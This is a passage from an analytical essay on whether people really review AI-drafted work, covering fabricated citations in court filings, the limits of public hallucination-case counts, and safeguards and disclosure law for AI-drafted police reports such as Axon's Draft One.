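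In Kearney's case, the New York lawyer had given the research to a 2025 law graduate, who used AI tools from the legal publisher LexisNexis. She asked the graduate to confirm every citation and accepted an assurance that this had been done. After the errors came out, she fired the graduate and told the court that the graduate seemed unable to do basic research without AI, a claim she had an obvious interest in making. Kearney criticised her for not using the mistake to train the graduate.

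Researchers could test the argument by giving briefs with planted errors to two groups of junior lawyers, one that had spent a year drafting with AI and one that had drafted without it. The errors should be misdescriptions of real cases, because spotting those takes legal judgement, whereas anyone with a database can detect invented case names.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the best-known public list of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. Vaquill, an AI vendor, reports that the list contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. In June, The Straits Times had reported 1,600 cases, including 1,116 in the United States.

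A cumulative list can only grow, and Charlotin adds older rulings as he learns of them, so the growing total doesn't mean that lawyers are getting worse. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research in which the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, but judges may also have stopped writing rulings about something they now see often, or opponents may have started settling the matter privately.

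Nobody can calculate from the list how often sign-off fails, either. The failure rate is the number of AI-drafted filings that went out with an error divided by the number of all AI-drafted filings. Charlotin's list gives neither figure, because it leaves out filings whose errors nobody noticed and filings that people checked properly. Its 2,184 cases are therefore consistent with very different failure rates. If lawyers and litigants had made a million AI-assisted filings and courts had caught half of the faulty ones, the rate would be about 0.4%. If they had made 100,000 and courts had caught one faulty filing in ten, it would be about 22%.

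Even a careful opponent may notice only some of the errors. In Kearney's case, court staff found eight problems in the brief, while the opposing lawyers flagged one quotation. In the Lexos case, Overstock gave the court a table of false citations, but nothing in the electronic case record alerted Robinson to it, and she didn't see the problem until months later. The errors that people catch are also likely to be the easiest to prove. A database search can show that a case was invented, but lawyers can argue about whether a brief misdescribes a real one.

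Many people on the list aren't lawyers, including litigants who represent themselves. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of US federal court records, finds that these litigants' share of non-prisoner civil cases rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. If more people without legal training draft their own filings with AI, the list could grow without any lawyer becoming less careful.

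Most court filings are public, unlike messages to patients, so a better estimate is possible. Researchers could draw briefs at random, look up every citation and count the false ones, whether or not anyone had complained. This would measure how often false citations get past review in legal filings generally. To link those errors to AI, researchers would also need to know how each brief was written, and few courts collect that information reliably.

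### Police reports drafted from a recording

A police officer has usually witnessed the events in her report, whereas Cooper had no part in writing the cases his brief cited. In 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras, introduced a report-writing product called Draft One. It transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and an OpenAI language model turns the transcript into a narrative, leaving bracketed gaps for details the recording doesn't supply. The officer fills in or deletes the gaps, edits the text and confirms that she has reviewed it.

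When it launched, Draft One used only the audio from a recording. If an officer saw a man drop a bag but nobody mentioned it, the draft would omit the bag and might not leave a gap for it. The officer would have to remember the bag while reading a fluent account of what people said. In a similar situation, editors of AI drafts left out the baking powder.

A police officer's memory is also evidence, so anchoring on an AI draft is a more serious problem in a police report than in an email. The American Civil Liberties Union has argued that reading an AI draft could change what an officer remembers. A court might later treat her report and her testimony as two sources that agree, although the draft had shaped both. If she recorded her own account before seeing the draft, lawyers could at least compare the two.

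GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026), relaying a *Guardian* investigation, describes a police officer in England who used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's personal statement. The woman's former husband had threatened her and her children with a knife. The officer uploaded transcripts of conversations with her and asked for a harsh, emotional statement that would move the judge. Such statements exist so that victims can describe the effect of a crime themselves. Even if this one contained no false facts, its tone came from the officer's instructions, and a judge reading it would have no way to know this.

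### Safeguards against unread approval

Axon designed several features to stop officers from approving drafts unread. The bracketed gaps force an officer to go to particular places in the text. Police departments can also have the software insert absurd sentences, which the officer must find and remove. Like the cancers inserted into routine mammogram screening, these errors are planted in live work, but they are far easier to spot.

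In late 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing AI report software when a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. A Disney film had been playing in the background. Any officer who glanced at the draft would catch that error or an absurd sentence inserted on purpose, but she could still miss a threat that the software had attributed to the wrong person. To test whether officers catch believable errors, a department would have to plant some and make sure that none reached a signed report.

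The bracketed gaps have a similar weakness, because they draw attention to what the software has marked as missing. An officer who fills in four gaps may feel that she has reviewed the report. Requiring a minimum number of edits or a forced pause would be no better. Doell's exhibit-number edits would have met the minimum, and a pause can delay a signature without making anyone read the report.

The safeguards are hard to evaluate if nobody keeps the draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One didn't keep the original text after the officer had finished with it. Without that text, a defence lawyer who finds a false sentence in the signed report can't tell whether the model or the officer wrote it.

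A California law, SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires police agencies to have a policy under which any official report written wholly or partly with AI includes a statement that AI was used and the name of the program. The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings the software drew on.

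The disclosure requirement applies however carefully the officer checked the draft, whereas the EU's labelling rule exempts reviewed text. By signing, the officer also promises more than a lawyer does under Rule 11. A lawyer certifies a belief formed after reasonable inquiry, while the officer states that the facts are true. That is fair to ask for events she witnessed, but for a conversation that took place behind her while the camera was recording, she may have only the draft and the audio to go on.

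Under the law, only the official report, not the draft, counts as the officer's statement. A defence lawyer can't present a sentence the officer deleted from the draft as something she once claimed. But if that sentence was accurate, the saved draft may show what the report left out.

California agencies will therefore have both the draft and the signed version of their AI-assisted reports. If they also keep the recordings, researchers could measure the errors that officers missed before signing, using the method already described for doctors' visit notes. This would not work for what officers report seeing off camera.

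The best-known experiment on AI-drafted police reports, a randomised trial by Adams and colleagues (2024), measured how long officers took to write reports but not how they edited the drafts. It covered 85 patrol officers and 755 reports at a medium-sized American police department, and found that AI assistance made no significant difference to writing time. The officers may have used the time they saved on typing to check the draft against their memory, or to fix its style. The first drafts that California now requires agencies to keep would help to show which.
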